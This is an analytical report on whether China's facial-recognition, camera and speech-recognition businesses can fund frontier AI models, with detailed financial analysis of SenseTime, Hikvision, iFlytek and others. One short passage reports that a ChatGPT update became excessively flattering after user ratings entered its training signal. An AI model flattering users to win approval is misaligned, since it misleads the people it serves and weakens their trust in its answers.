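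According to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang thinks Western governments have considered only the privacy side of facial recognition and ignored the economic cost of withholding data. Drawing on the earlier study, he suggests treating access to government data as public infrastructure. This advice fits his findings for products that need government data, but the findings cannot show how many products do.

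Later researchers have mostly used the work to study other questions. The economics catalogue IDEAS lists about 70 works that had cited *Data-intensive innovation and the State* by October 2026, on subjects such as open government data, robots and crime. None has a title that mentions a replication with new facial-recognition contracts or a test on language models. The evidence for the result therefore comes mainly from one research group and from contracts signed before 2020.

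In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argued that censorship harms research while surveillance supplies data. They concluded that China might lead in AI as a whole if the next stage required larger datasets for existing methods, but that the United States would probably stay ahead if it required new ideas. ChatGPT, released a year later, did depend on a huge dataset, but the data was text, which police cameras do not collect.

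### What frontier models learn from

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Multimodal models, which also handle images, sound or video, need examples of these matched with descriptions.

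Street-camera footage is mostly a poor fit for training frontier models. Ten views of one person, labelled with a name, are ideal for teaching a system to recognise that person, but they contain no explanations, arguments or code. A video model could learn something from the footage about how crowds and traffic move, but thousands of hours of the same crossing would add little to what a varied collection of ordinary videos already provides.

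Consumer platforms hold both behavioural data and content. Behavioural data records what users do, such as watching a clip for eleven seconds, skipping the next one and buying a kettle. These records are valuable for advertising because they are very good for predicting what a user will do next, but a model can learn almost nothing about chemistry or programming from them. Content, which includes videos, articles, reviews and product descriptions, is much closer to what a general model needs. Behavioural data can help to sort it, for example by showing which answers readers found useful.

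DeepSeek and Moonshot got near the frontier without a shopping or video platform, which suggests that neither is essential. DeepSeek improved the reasoning of its R1 model mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards those that work. The rewards came largely from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. MacroPolo had pointed out in 2019 that reinforcement learning might make user data less important and chips and researchers more important.

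Private data still has some value, which may be growing as public text runs short. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, says in *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) that frontier developers have largely used up the open web. It says the scarce material is now inside companies and institutions: industrial and operating records, paywalled databases, and measurements from machines and sensors. A supplier of factory inspection systems might have access to some of this material, but a supplier of police cameras mostly would not.

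Data from narrow AI may matter most in robotics, though even there companies are making new data instead of relying on existing data. Chinese humanoid-robot start-ups record and simulate physical movement, and the state has paid for centres in several cities where people train robots.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that China's big technology companies treat their data as a competitive advantage and are reluctant to sell it through the state's data exchanges. A platform's data is therefore most likely to help the platform's own models. Open government data is a weak substitute, since 85% of it was incomplete in 2023.

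A lab can still buy data privately. The commission cites estimates that China's data market exceeds 200 billion yuan a year ($30 billion), with most of the trade in direct deals between two parties. If the right data is for sale, a lab with money does not need a narrow AI business to produce it. Company accounts are little help in judging what data is worth, because Chinese accounting rules value it at what it cost to produce, so a valuable dataset and a useless one can appear at the same figure. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland exchanges, with iFlytek among the largest holders, had recorded data assets of 3.8 billion yuan in total (about $560 million), less than one lab's yearly bill of about 5 billion yuan.

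### Legal limits on reuse

Bombardini asked whether the Chinese government restricts what companies may do with data from its contracts. The rules were looser when firms signed the contracts in the Beraja study than they are now. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both date from 2021. The second lets organisations use images from cameras in public places only for public security, unless the person shown separately consents to another use. On its face, this forbids a company from training a shop-monitoring product on police footage, which is the most direct version of the mechanism in the study.

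The law less clearly closes the indirect route. A company might train software on police video for the police, as its contract requires, and later adapt the trained software for shops without using the video again. Beraja and colleagues could not distinguish between the two routes, and did not need to for their purposes. The difference could be decisive legally, and much depends on how strictly officials enforce the rule.

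Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to train on lawfully obtained data and have consent or another legal basis for using any personal information in it. Chinese regulators also classify some data as "important" or "core" and limit its use and transfer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission adds that Chinese law gives companies rights to hold, process and sell data but no clear right to own it, which makes them cautious about building a business on data.

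Some companies restrict themselves further. In its *MIUI 13 Security White Paper*, the phone maker Xiaomi promises not to train its camera software on users' pictures and says it relies on open and purchased datasets. The promise covers one feature of an older system, but it shows that a company with billions of images may still choose to buy training data.

### Logs from chatbots and coding tools

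Chatbot conversations are far more useful to a language model than shopping records because they show what people ask, where answers fail and how users correct them. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so it could train on chats and coding sessions unless users opted out, which suggests it expected this data to help.

Coding tools provide some of the clearest evidence, because programmers accept or reject each suggestion. In September 2025 the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor said it had used these decisions to retrain its autocomplete model. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is an example of Lee's loop, though in a product with one narrow task.

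User feedback can also make general models worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. People often give pleasant answers high ratings, so more ratings do not necessarily produce a better model.

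These logs also come from general models, not from narrow AI. An existing advertising or video business can help a company collect them by giving it an audience for a chatbot. ByteDance can promote its chatbot Doubao to users of its other apps, while Moonshot has to find users some other way. A rival can make up for some of this distribution advantage by buying advertising.

### Video generation

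The case for consumer data is strongest for video generation, where a general model can learn directly from the data a narrow AI business collects. Video models need many clips with varied scenes, movement and camera angles, and short-video apps receive such clips every day. Many clips come with sound, titles and comments, which help in writing the descriptions that training requires. Viewing records can help filter out broken or dull clips.

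Chinese companies' releases fit this account. Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short video, launched the video generator Kling in June 2024, and ByteDance followed with its Seedance models. Both companies also had money, engineers and chips, so their success does not show how much their platforms' videos contributed. Training the same model with and without those videos would measure their contribution, but companies seldom publish such comparisons.

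MiniMax has no short-video platform on the scale of Douyin or Kuaishou, but its Hailuo video generator has competed with those of the platforms' owners since 2024, so a developer does not strictly need a platform's video archive to compete. Companies outside China have such archives too. Google confirmed in 2025 that it trains its models, including the video generator Veo, on part of YouTube's collection, which comes from users all over the world.

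## The accounts of China's facial-recognition companies

Police contracts helped Chinese firms produce more facial-recognition software, but the study that found this lacked data on whether the firms made money. The accounts of the four vision firms, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, show that they all spent far more than they earned and that investors covered the difference.

### Losses from 2018 to 2021

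Caixin's *China's AI Quartet Walk Through the Valley of Death* (2021) calculated from the four firms' prospectuses that together they spent 1.85 yuan for every yuan of revenue from 2018 to 2020. They lost 13.3 billion yuan over the period (about $2.0 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate used for every year below so that currency movements do not look like growth). Research, sales and administration accounted for 1.35 of the 1.85 yuan, and most of the spending was on staff. Over eight years the firms raised 50 billion yuan from private investors ($7.8 billion by Caixin's conversion), more than three times their revenue from 2018 to 2020.

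The firms relied heavily on public buyers. Security work brought in 98% of Yitu's revenue in 2020 and more than 60% of CloudWalk's and Megvii's. Some security customers were private, but governments paid for many of the projects. SenseTime had a wider range of products, including software for phones and cars, but 40% of its revenue in 2020 came from its Smart City business, whose systems mainly serve municipal governments.

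The figures below for 2018 to 2020 come from *Financial Information*, the accounts chapter of SenseTime's 2021 prospectus. The 2021 figures come from the company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2022*.

| SenseTime, million yuan | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,853 ($277m) | 3,027 ($452m) | 3,446 ($514m) | 4,700 ($702m) |
| Smart City share of revenue | 29% | 42% | 40% | 46% |
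| Research and development | 849 ($127m) | 1,916 ($286m) | 2,454 ($366m) | 3,614 ($539m) |
| Operating loss | 339 ($51m) | 1,607 ($240m) | 1,812 ($270m) | 3,730 ($557m) |
| Net loss | 3,433 ($512m) | 4,968 ($741m) | 12,158 ($1,815m) | 17,177 ($2,564m) |

The operating losses are a better guide to these businesses than the net losses, which look worse than they were. SenseTime had sold investors preferred shares, which it recorded as debt. Whenever the company's valuation rose, so did this debt, and SenseTime recorded the increase as a loss although no cash had left the company. These charges made up 17.4 billion of the 20.6 billion yuan that SenseTime lost from 2018 to 2020. Caixin's total for all four firms must exclude most of these charges, since it is smaller than SenseTime's net loss alone.

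In its growth years, the existing business of SenseTime, the largest of the four companies, produced almost no cash to fund research of any kind. From 2018 to 2020, its operations used 4.85 billion yuan of cash, and it spent 5.22 billion on research. Without the research, its operations would have brought in about 370 million yuan ($55 million) over the three years, before the company bought any servers. Even that figure is too high, because some research costs, such as share awards to staff, used no cash.

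### Why surveillance work paid badly

A city might want to detect illegal parking, overflowing bins and crowds near a station, and each task would have its own cameras and local rules. An AI engineer told Caixin that most staff at the vision firms served particular customers, and that the workforce grew with every new order. SenseTime had 5,300 employees in mid-2021, and even Yitu, the smallest of the four, had 1,700.

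SenseTime tried to solve this by automating the work. Its research staff produced 0.44 commercial models per person in 2019 and 9.35 in 2022, and its city platform eventually contained about 35,000 models, many of them for rare situations. But its research budget doubled over the same period, even though each model cost less to produce.

Hardware was a second cost. SenseTime bought servers, chips and other components from outside suppliers and paid subcontractors for basic installation and maintenance. Together these costs fell from 41% of its revenue in 2018 to 26% in 2020, after it began to favour standard software. Its gross margin rose from 56% to 71% over the same period. By then the main problem was the cost of research and administration, which exceeded its gross profit.

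Hardware also tied up cash because SenseTime sometimes bought extra products and services for customers and waited for repayment. SenseTime was in effect lending money to its customers while it was unprofitable. Its other receivables, which consist mainly of these advances, grew from 115 million to 2,248 million yuan ($336 million) during 2019. It began to limit the practice in 2020.

Competition was growing too. Caixin reported that the technology had become easier to copy, that the camera maker Hikvision was investing heavily in its own software, and that Alibaba and Tencent had entered the market. Firms had also bid lower prices for police contracts that came with more data. The evidence that price cuts caused SenseTime's losses is weaker, since its gross margin was rising at the time. Competition may have hurt it more by limiting sales and raising the cost of keeping up with rivals.

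### Cities that paid late

The accounts show late payment most clearly. SenseTime's Smart City customers took 203 days to pay in 2018, 456 in 2020 and 490 in the first half of 2021, when its other customers took 208. SenseTime calculated these figures by dividing the average amount customers owed by revenue for the period and multiplying by the number of days in the period.

In mid-2021 SenseTime's Smart City customers owed it 2,165 million yuan ($323 million), after deductions for doubtful debts. Four months later SenseTime had collected 3.4% of that, compared with 21.1% of what its other customers owed.

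SenseTime usually sold its city software to systems integrators, which combine products from several suppliers and sell the package to a city. In *Risk Factors* (2021), another chapter of the prospectus, SenseTime warned that its customers might be unable to pay because their own customers had paid late. It blamed the pandemic, which had diverted city budgets, and slow public-sector approvals. Payment times had already lengthened in 2019, before the pandemic made the delays worse.

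SenseTime's directors told investors in 2021 that the risk of failing to recover debts more than a year old was relatively low. The next year the company booked losses of 1,668 million yuan ($249 million), mostly on money it no longer expected to collect. These losses exceeded the Smart City business's revenue for the year.

At the end of 2024, customers owed SenseTime 6,974 million yuan ($1.0 billion), or 185% of that year's revenue, and the company had written down about two thirds of this debt. SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* says that old debts "remain challenging" to collect because some customers, especially in the public sector, face budget constraints. In mid-2026, customers still owed 3,261 million yuan ($487 million) for work more than three years old.

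NetPosa, a Beijing supplier of video-surveillance systems, fared much worse than SenseTime, although its ratio of receivables to revenue was lower than SenseTime's in 2024. NetPosa's receivables reached 120% of its annual revenue, which meant customers owed it for more than 14 months of work. Much of that money never arrived, and NetPosa's sales then collapsed. A supplier in this position cannot afford to start new projects unless lenders cover the gap. NetPosa may have had other problems, but the unpaid bills left it with little money to survive on despite years of reported growth.

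SenseTime could wait longer because investors had given it so much cash. It held 11.9 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) in cash and term deposits at the end of 2024.

### American sanctions

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii, Yitu and a SenseTime subsidiary on its Entity List, accusing them of involvement in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. CloudWalk and NetPosa followed in 2020. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American goods, software or technology, as well as some foreign products with American content. SenseTime had tried to distance itself from Xinjiang by selling its stakes in two ventures there in 2019, according to Fortune (2021). One was SenseNets, a facial-recognition company it had owned jointly with NetPosa.

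In December 2021, days before SenseTime was due to list in Hong Kong, the US Treasury imposed a second set of sanctions that barred Americans from buying its shares. SenseTime published its *Supplemental Prospectus* (2021) with a new timetable on December 20 and listed ten days later. The Treasury extended the ban to the other three firms the same month. Megvii had already failed to list in the United States and Hong Kong, and Caixin reported that political risk was making foreign investors hesitate.

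American sanctions were a serious problem for companies that depended on outside funding, but they do not explain why the business itself lost money. They did not make Chinese cities pay late or stop SenseTime from building a large computing system. SenseTime was running 27,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, by the end of 2022 and 45,000 a year later. The sanctions may still have raised its costs or limited its choice of chips.

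### SenseTime turns to generative AI

SenseTime's Smart City revenue fell from 2,143 million yuan ($320 million) in 2021 to 1,096 million ($164 million) in 2022, even though the number of cities using its platform rose from 140 to 162. Average revenue per city fell by more than half. The company said that pandemic lockdowns had delayed projects and that it had chosen to focus on its best customers to improve cash flow.

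The revenue did not return after the pandemic restrictions ended. SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* put Smart City at less than 10% of total revenue, or under 341 million yuan ($51 million). The company described this as a strategic move towards other businesses. It then began reporting Smart City within a broader category, so later figures for computer vision also include work for private companies.

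Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, replaced the lost sales. SenseTime's revenue from it tripled in 2023 to 1,184 million yuan ($177 million) and reached 3,630 million ($542 million) in 2025. That category includes services for training, adapting and running models on SenseTime's computers, so some of this revenue comes from customers developing their own models. By mid-2026 SenseTime was also supplying computing services to four other developers of general models.

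The new business needed more equipment, and SenseTime's gross margin fell from 67% in 2022 to 44% in 2023. By 2025 the company was growing again, but its margin had fallen to 41%. SenseTime blamed the latest decline on its data-centre business.

SenseTime's years in vision did help it move to general models. In 2021 it was building a large data centre in Shanghai to mass-produce models for its existing customers. The centre opened in 2022, the same year SenseTime trained a language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). So the company already had computers, researchers and experience with large models when ChatGPT appeared. But most of the money for this came from shareholders, who have historically been SenseTime's main source of cash, according to its annual results. SenseTime thus took the share-price route to general models, and little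 of the cash came from cities.

### The first half of 2026

SenseTime announced its first profit as a listed company in August 2026, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows where the profit came from.

| SenseTime, first half of 2026 | Million yuan | Million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,911 | 434 |
| Gross profit | 1,206 | 180 |
| Research and development | −1,756 | −262 |
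| Sales and administration | −789 | −118 |
| Grants, other income and reversed write-downs | 156 | 23 |
| Operating result before other gains | −1,182 | −176 |
| Other gains | 2,127 | 318 |
| Operating profit | 945 | 141 |
| Interest, losses at associated companies, preferred shares and tax | −328 | −49 |
| Reported profit | 617 | 92 |

Without the other gains, SenseTime would have had an operating loss of about 1,182 million yuan. Most of those gains came from its stakes in several AI companies, which rose in value after the companies went public. SenseTime recorded fair-value gains of 4,588 million yuan ($685 million), but 3,198 million ($477 million) belonged to outside investors in funds it controls.

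Another 521 million yuan ($78 million) came from giving up control of some subsidiaries, which then became joint ventures. SenseTime booked a gain because the estimated value of its remaining stakes exceeded the businesses' carrying value. Disposals of subsidiaries cost the company 130 million yuan ($19 million) in cash in the same six months, according to its cash-flow statement.

The Standard (2026) reported that a rally in AI-related assets had helped cover SenseTime's operating losses. The company prefers to cite an adjusted net loss of 386 million yuan ($58 million). This figure leaves out unrealised investment gains, but it includes gains from disposals and adds back the cost of staff share awards, so it understates how far the company is from covering its costs from its own business.

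SenseTime could still turn some of its investment gains into cash by selling stakes in listed companies, which it valued at 5.0 billion yuan ($751 million) in its June 2026 accounts. Part of the proceeds would go to the outside investors in its funds. In the first half of the year, SenseTime put more money into investments than it took out.

SenseTime's operations used 764 million yuan ($114 million) in cash, and the company spent another 2,292 million ($342 million) on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of about minus 3.1 billion yuan ($456 million). An April share sale raised 2,831 million yuan ($423 million), which covered most of the shortfall.

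SenseTime also disclosed that during the half-year it spent about HK$1,478 million (roughly 1.27 billion yuan, or $189 million) from its two latest share sales on generative AI research and related product development. That is equal to 72% of its whole research budget for the period. The company's cash from different sources is mixed together, so the 72% is not an exact measure of who funded the research, but new shareholders plainly paid for far more of it than cities did.

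### Can computer vision pay for the research?

SenseTime's computer vision business brought in 497 million yuan ($74 million) in the first half of 2026, while the company spent 1,756 million yuan on research. Applying the funding test properly requires the profit from computer vision, but SenseTime publishes neither that figure nor gross margin by business line. According to its accounts, directors review the results of the group as a whole. The calculation therefore has to use several assumed margins.

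| Assumed gross margin on computer vision | Gross profit, first half of 2026 | Share of research covered |
|---|---|---|
| 41%, the company's average in the period | 206 million yuan ($31 million) | 12% |
| 70%, the company's average in 2021 | 346 million yuan ($52 million) | 20% |
| 100%, an impossible upper limit | 497 million yuan ($74 million) | 28% |

The 70% case may be the most realistic, because vision products dominated sales in 2021. But all three cases are too favourable, because they leave out the costs of sales staff, administration and the research that vision products need. Even if computer vision cost nothing to provide, its revenue would cover less than a third of SenseTime's research spending.

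SenseTime does not say how much of its research goes to general models, so the shortfall on frontier work alone could be smaller. But a lab near the frontier needs about 5 billion yuan a year, or 2.5 billion ($373 million) for six months, and all of SenseTime's computer vision revenue would cover only a fifth of that.

SenseTime as a whole also fails the test. Its cash from operations, with its entire research budget added back, was at most 992 million yuan ($148 million) for the half-year, before equipment spending. That is about 40% of the frontier bill, and most of the cash probably came from generative AI, which made up 80% of sales. Customers in mainland China accounted for 86% of revenue, so these results mainly reflect the home market.

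SenseTime says that its computer-vision business made its first profit in 2025 and had positive cash flow for a second year. But the business's sales were only 1,083 million yuan ($162 million), up 3%. A profit margin of 20%, which would be excellent by the company's past standards, would have yielded 217 million yuan ($32 million), or 6% of SenseTime's research spending that year. The business can perhaps support itself now, but it is too small to fund anything much larger.

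### Vision customers as an entry point

SenseTime says computer vision matters beyond its own revenue because it is a "key entry point" into industries and overseas markets, through which the company can sell newer products. It has served more than 4,500 vision customers, and 67% of its vision revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers that had also bought the year before. A city or factory that already uses SenseTime's cameras and software may be more willing to buy its newer products than one that doesn't.

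SenseTime's overseas revenue rose 127% in the first half of 2026 to 413 million yuan ($62 million), which it attributes partly to its established vision products. This growth helps the company but is little evidence of what China's domestic market can fund.

In 2023, when SenseTime's generative AI business was starting, more than 70% of that business's customers had been new to the company within the previous twelve months. Average revenue from the remaining customers grew by about half, so old relationships had some value, but most buyers had not come through them. To show whether this has changed, SenseTime would have to publish how much its vision customers later spend on general models.

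General models may also make narrow AI more profitable by finally reducing the amount of custom work in surveillance. The share of vision projects that used multimodal models or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about 60% in 2025. SenseTime uses the large models to interpret unusual situations and small ones to do routine work cheaply.

SenseTime develops general models, but its results do not place it at the frontier. It compares SenseNova 6.8-Flash-Lite, released in August 2026, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from their developers' cheaper lines. It reports stronger results in images, saying its best generator matches OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Its specialization in vision may well give it an advantage there. But its research spending fell 17% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, while MiniMax's more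 than doubled. MiniMax and Zhipu now each spend more on research than SenseTime.

### CloudWalk, Megvii and Yitu

In 2021 CloudWalk told regulators that it would make a profit by 2023 after cutting its costs by 60%. It listed in Shanghai in 2022, but its revenue fell from about 1.1 billion yuan ($160 million) in 2021 to about 400 million ($60 million) in 2024, when it lost roughly 700 million ($104 million). CloudWalk released a language model called Congrong in 2023, but its entire 2024 revenue would pay for only about a month of research at a lab near the frontier.

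Megvii won approval for a Shanghai listing in September 2021 but never completed it, and withdrew its application in 2024. Its co-founder Yin Qi had said in 2020 that China's AI companies were entering a "Valley of Death" that might last 18 to 24 months. The vision companies have supplied frontier labs with experienced people, but not much money from their sales. Yin has since become chairman of StepFun, an independent lab, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, is a former SenseTime vice-president.

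Yitu is the hardest to assess because it has published little about its finances since June 2021, when it halted its Shanghai listing after the exchange asked for more business and financial details. At the time, it hoped to become profitable by 2025 if revenue grew by 35% a year and it cut expenses by 43%.

None of the three has released a model that competes with the best from Moonshot or DeepSeek. Of the four vision firms, only SenseTime still develops general models on a large scale, mainly with its shareholders' money.

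## The accounts of camera makers and speech-recognition suppliers

The vision firms lost money on surveillance, but the companies that make the cameras earn steady profits from it. The largest, Hangzhou-based Hikvision, made a net profit of 14.2 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) on revenue of 92.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in 2025, according to the results it filed in April (海康威视, 2026). Its smaller rival Dahua made a net profit of 3.9 billion yuan ($576 million) on revenue of 32.7 billion yuan ($4.9 billion), according to Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

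| Hikvision, billion yuan | Revenue | Net profit | Sales to Chinese public bodies | Public bodies' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81.4 ($12.2bn) | 16.8 ($2.5bn) | 19.2 ($2.9bn) | 24% |
| 2022 | 83.2 ($12.4bn) | 12.8 ($1.9bn) | 16.1 ($2.4bn) | 19% |
| 2023 | 89.3 ($13.3bn) | 14.1 ($2.1bn) | 15.4 ($2.3bn) | 17% |
| 2024 | 92.5 ($13.8bn) | 12.0 ($1.8bn) | 13.5 ($2.0bn) | 15% |
| 2025 | 92.5 ($13.8bn) | 14.2 ($2.1bn) | 12.9 ($1.9bn) | 14% |

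Dahua also made a profit in each of these years. Its largest profit, 7.4 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) in 2023, came largely from selling its stake in the electric-car maker Leapmotor.

Hikvision's profit is still growing. Its third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026), puts net profit for the first nine months of 2026 at 12.9 billion yuan ($1.9 billion), up 39% on a year earlier. One-off government grants made up only about 1% of that profit.

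### Why cameras pay

Hikvision sells more than 30,000 products, mostly standard equipment that it can make in volume. A dealer can order a thousand identical cameras with recognition software already installed, and Hikvision does not need to send engineers to write a new program for each site, which the vision firms often did.

Large sales also make research affordable. Hikvision spends about an eighth of its revenue on research, or roughly 12 billion yuan a year ($1.8 billion), and Dahua spent 13% in 2025, or 4.3 billion yuan ($648 million). SenseTime spent 60% of its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. Cameras also have higher margins than people often expect of hardware. Hikvision's gross margin was 49% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 41% at SenseTime in the first half.

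Hikvision also has many kinds of customers, so late payment by cities does less damage. A broker's note, *2025 年报及 2026 一季报业绩亮眼，盈利能力持续释放* (2026), puts its 2025 revenue at 58.2 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) in China and 34.3 billion ($5.1 billion), or 37% of the total, abroad. Within China, large businesses bought more than public bodies did, at 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), and small businesses bought 8.8 billion ($1.3 billion). Most of the remaining 19.4 billion ($2.9 billion) came from newer lines such as industrial robots, thermal cameras and data storage. From 2023 to 2025, Hikvision's operations brought in 55 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) of cash, well above its net profit of 40 billion ($6.0 billion), so these profits did not consist of unpaid bills.

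每日经济新闻's *海康威视第三季度 营收、扣非净利增速双双创新高* (2026), a promotional column in a Chinese business newspaper, credits face and number-plate recognition with bringing Hikvision lasting returns. That is plausible, but Hikvision would sell many cameras without recognition software, so its profit overstates what narrow AI earns. DeepGlint, a Beijing vision-software company, has done far worse. DeepGlint's *2025 年年度报告* (2026) reports that its parent company had accumulated losses of 507 million yuan ($76 million) by the end of 2025, which prevented it from paying a dividend.

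### Government purchases are shrinking

Hikvision's sales to Chinese public bodies fell by a third between 2021 and 2025. The figure is an imperfect measure of surveillance spending because it also covers systems for traffic, rivers and emergency services, and some cities may have switched to other suppliers. Hikvision has also been turning down less profitable work since mid-2024, but the decline began well before that. It is consistent with the tight city budgets that SenseTime blamed for its unpaid bills.

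Hikvision has responded by growing elsewhere. In 2024 its newer businesses and its overseas sales of security products together exceeded its traditional domestic sales for the first time, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Another broker's note, *观澜大模型加速落地，高回报凸显投资价值* (2026), forecasts that the traditional domestic business will recover. This forecast has some early support, since Hikvision told investors in October that the business had grown in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *海康威视：三季度创新业务依然保持较高增长，海外主业稳健增长* (2026). But that business includes private customers, so the growth may not have come from the state.

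Even after a full recovery, profits would be fairly small. If all suppliers together sold three times as much to Chinese public bodies as Hikvision does, and all earned its net margin of 15%, their combined profit would be about 5.9 billion yuan ($890 million). That is slightly more than the 5 billion yuan ($750 million) that one lab near the frontier needs each year.

### What the camera makers' models do

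Hikvision launched a family of large models called Guanlan in 2023. Some interpret images, sound or X-rays, and others combine pictures with language. A guard can type a description of a person or vehicle and search a huge video archive within seconds. Hikvision says that its X-ray model cut the number of prohibited items missed in security checks by 70%, and that another model detects rubbish and illegal fishing in rivers.

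Hikvision's Guanlan models are broader than the old face-recognition systems, but the company builds them for its own products and for particular industries, and does not offer them as rivals to DeepSeek or Kimi. According to its filing, which gives no parameter counts, engineers halved the memory the models need so that customers can run them on cheaper equipment, often inside the camera itself. A frontier lab usually accepts a larger, more expensive model if it performs better. Dahua's Xinghan models serve much the same purposes as Guanlan.

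### Could Hikvision pay for a frontier lab?

Hikvision passes the funding test comfortably. Its cash flow varies a lot with inventory purchases and payment dates, so the table uses a three-year average. The table also includes an assumed 5 billion yuan a year of investment needed for the existing business, which is probably somewhat high for a company of this kind.

| Hikvision, yearly average for 2023–2025 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars | Share of one lab's yearly bill |
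|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 18.4 | 2.7 | |
| Assumed investment | −5.0 | −0.7 | |
| Internal funds | 13.4 | 2.0 | 268% |
| Dividends and share buybacks | −9.8 | −1.5 | |
| Left after payments to shareholders | 3.6 | 0.5 | 72% |

Hikvision could fund an investment of up to 13 billion yuan a year, so the result does not depend much on the amount assumed. The company already spends more than twice the cost of a lab on research, though for other purposes. Its internal funds would, however, cover only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research budget.

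China's domestic camera market alone could also support a frontier lab, but it would need money from businesses as well as public bodies. If every yuan of Hikvision's revenue produces the same amount of cash, its customers in China provide about 8.4 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) of internal funds, or 169% of the bill. Public bodies provide only 1.9 billion yuan ($280 million) of that, or 37% of the bill.

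Dahua is too small to fund frontier model development. Its operations brought in 3.9 billion yuan ($584 million) in 2025, which would cover only 78% of the cost even if it bought no equipment.

### Where Hikvision's profits go

Hikvision's payments to shareholders for 2025 came to 89% of the year's profit. It declared dividends of 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) and cancelled shares that it had bought back for another 2.0 billion yuan ($303 million).

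The largest beneficiary is the Chinese state. Three bodies belonging to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence and electronics company, hold 42% of Hikvision's shares. Their share of the 2025 dividend is about 4.4 billion yuan ($660 million), enough to cover 88% of a frontier lab's annual costs. The group could in principle spend this money on a lab, or vote for Hikvision to fund one. However, it has other uses for its income, and a lab would be a far riskier investment than a camera factory.

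Private shareholders have their own reasons to prefer cash dividends. Gong Hongjia, who owns 10.5% of the company, had pledged 28% of his shares by the end of 2025. Shareholders normally pledge shares as security for loans, which dividends help to repay.

Hikvision cross-subsidises new businesses. In April 2026 its board approved up to 2.8 billion yuan ($418 million) of financial support over three years for subsidiaries in its newer lines. But these businesses make products that it can sell through its existing dealers. If Hikvision built a general model, it would compete with the platform companies, and where it needs a language model, it can adapt one with open weights at little cost. Its decision to leave frontier models to others looks sensible, at least for its shareholders.

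### iFlytek

iFlytek is the closest direct test of the idea that narrow AI can fund general models. The company, based in Hefei, began with speech recognition and now sells teaching systems to schools, study tablets to parents, and software to courts, hospitals and city governments. It uses the income to develop a family of general models called Spark. Only 1.9% of its revenue came from abroad in 2025, so its accounts are almost entirely evidence about the home market.

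iFlytek's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, shows revenue of 27.1 billion yuan ($4.0 billion), up 16%. Education brought in a third of the revenue and 43% of the gross profit. The city business, which sells to governments and courts, brought in 3.6 billion yuan ($533 million), slightly less than in 2024. Within it, sales of government applications rose by 30%, while sales from building information systems fell by 23%.

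Very little of this becomes profit. iFlytek had 11.5 billion yuan of gross profit ($1.7 billion). It spent 5.2 billion ($775 million) on sales and marketing, 1.4 billion ($207 million) on administration and 4.4 billion ($663 million) on research, which left less than 0.5 billion ($69 million) before interest, bad debts and grants. Net profit was 839 million yuan ($125 million), but only 264 million ($39 million) without one-off items, mainly government grants of 636 million ($95 million). Even the lower figure may include some state support, because Chinese rules let companies count regular grants related to their normal business as ordinary income.

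iFlytek's accounting for research also raises its reported profit. Its total research spending was 5.4 billion yuan ($801 million), and it recorded 43% of that as an asset whose cost it will spread over later years. If it had charged the whole amount to 2025, its research costs would have been higher by 925 million yuan ($138 million), which exceeds its net profit.

iFlytek's operations brought in 3.2 billion yuan ($479 million) in cash and investment used 3.5 billion ($525 million), leaving a shortfall of about 0.3 billion ($46 million) after paying for all research. iFlytek does not say how much of the research went into general models, and many of its listed projects are for narrower products such as study tablets and driver assistance, so the table adds back three possible shares of the research spending.

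| Assumed share of research spent on general models | Internal funds, 2025 | Share of one lab's yearly bill | Share without one-off grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 billion yuan ($154m) | 21% | 8% |
| 50% | 2.4 billion yuan ($354m) | 47% | 35% |
| 100%, an upper limit | 5.1 billion yuan ($754m) | 101% | 88% |

The estimates are slightly too low, because the investment figure includes stakes in other companies. But the last row is unrealistic, since a company that stopped developing its tablets and school software would soon lose the customers who pay for everything else. iFlytek can probably cover between a fifth and a half of a frontier lab's costs from its own business. At the end of 2025 it also had 16.3 billion yuan ($2.4 billion), about seven months of sales, tied up in unpaid customer bills.

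### Who pays for Spark?

In the first half of 2026, iFlytek's research spending rose to more than 3 billion yuan ($448 million), over a quarter of revenue. Its *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026) reports a net loss of 204 million yuan ($30 million), or 637 million ($95 million) excluding one-off items, and operations used 945 million ($141 million) of cash. The first half is always weak because schools and governments tend to complete their projects late in the year, and in 2025 the fourth quarter produced 96% of the year's operating cash. But the loss excluding one-off items was 75% larger than a year earlier, and government sales fell by 3%.

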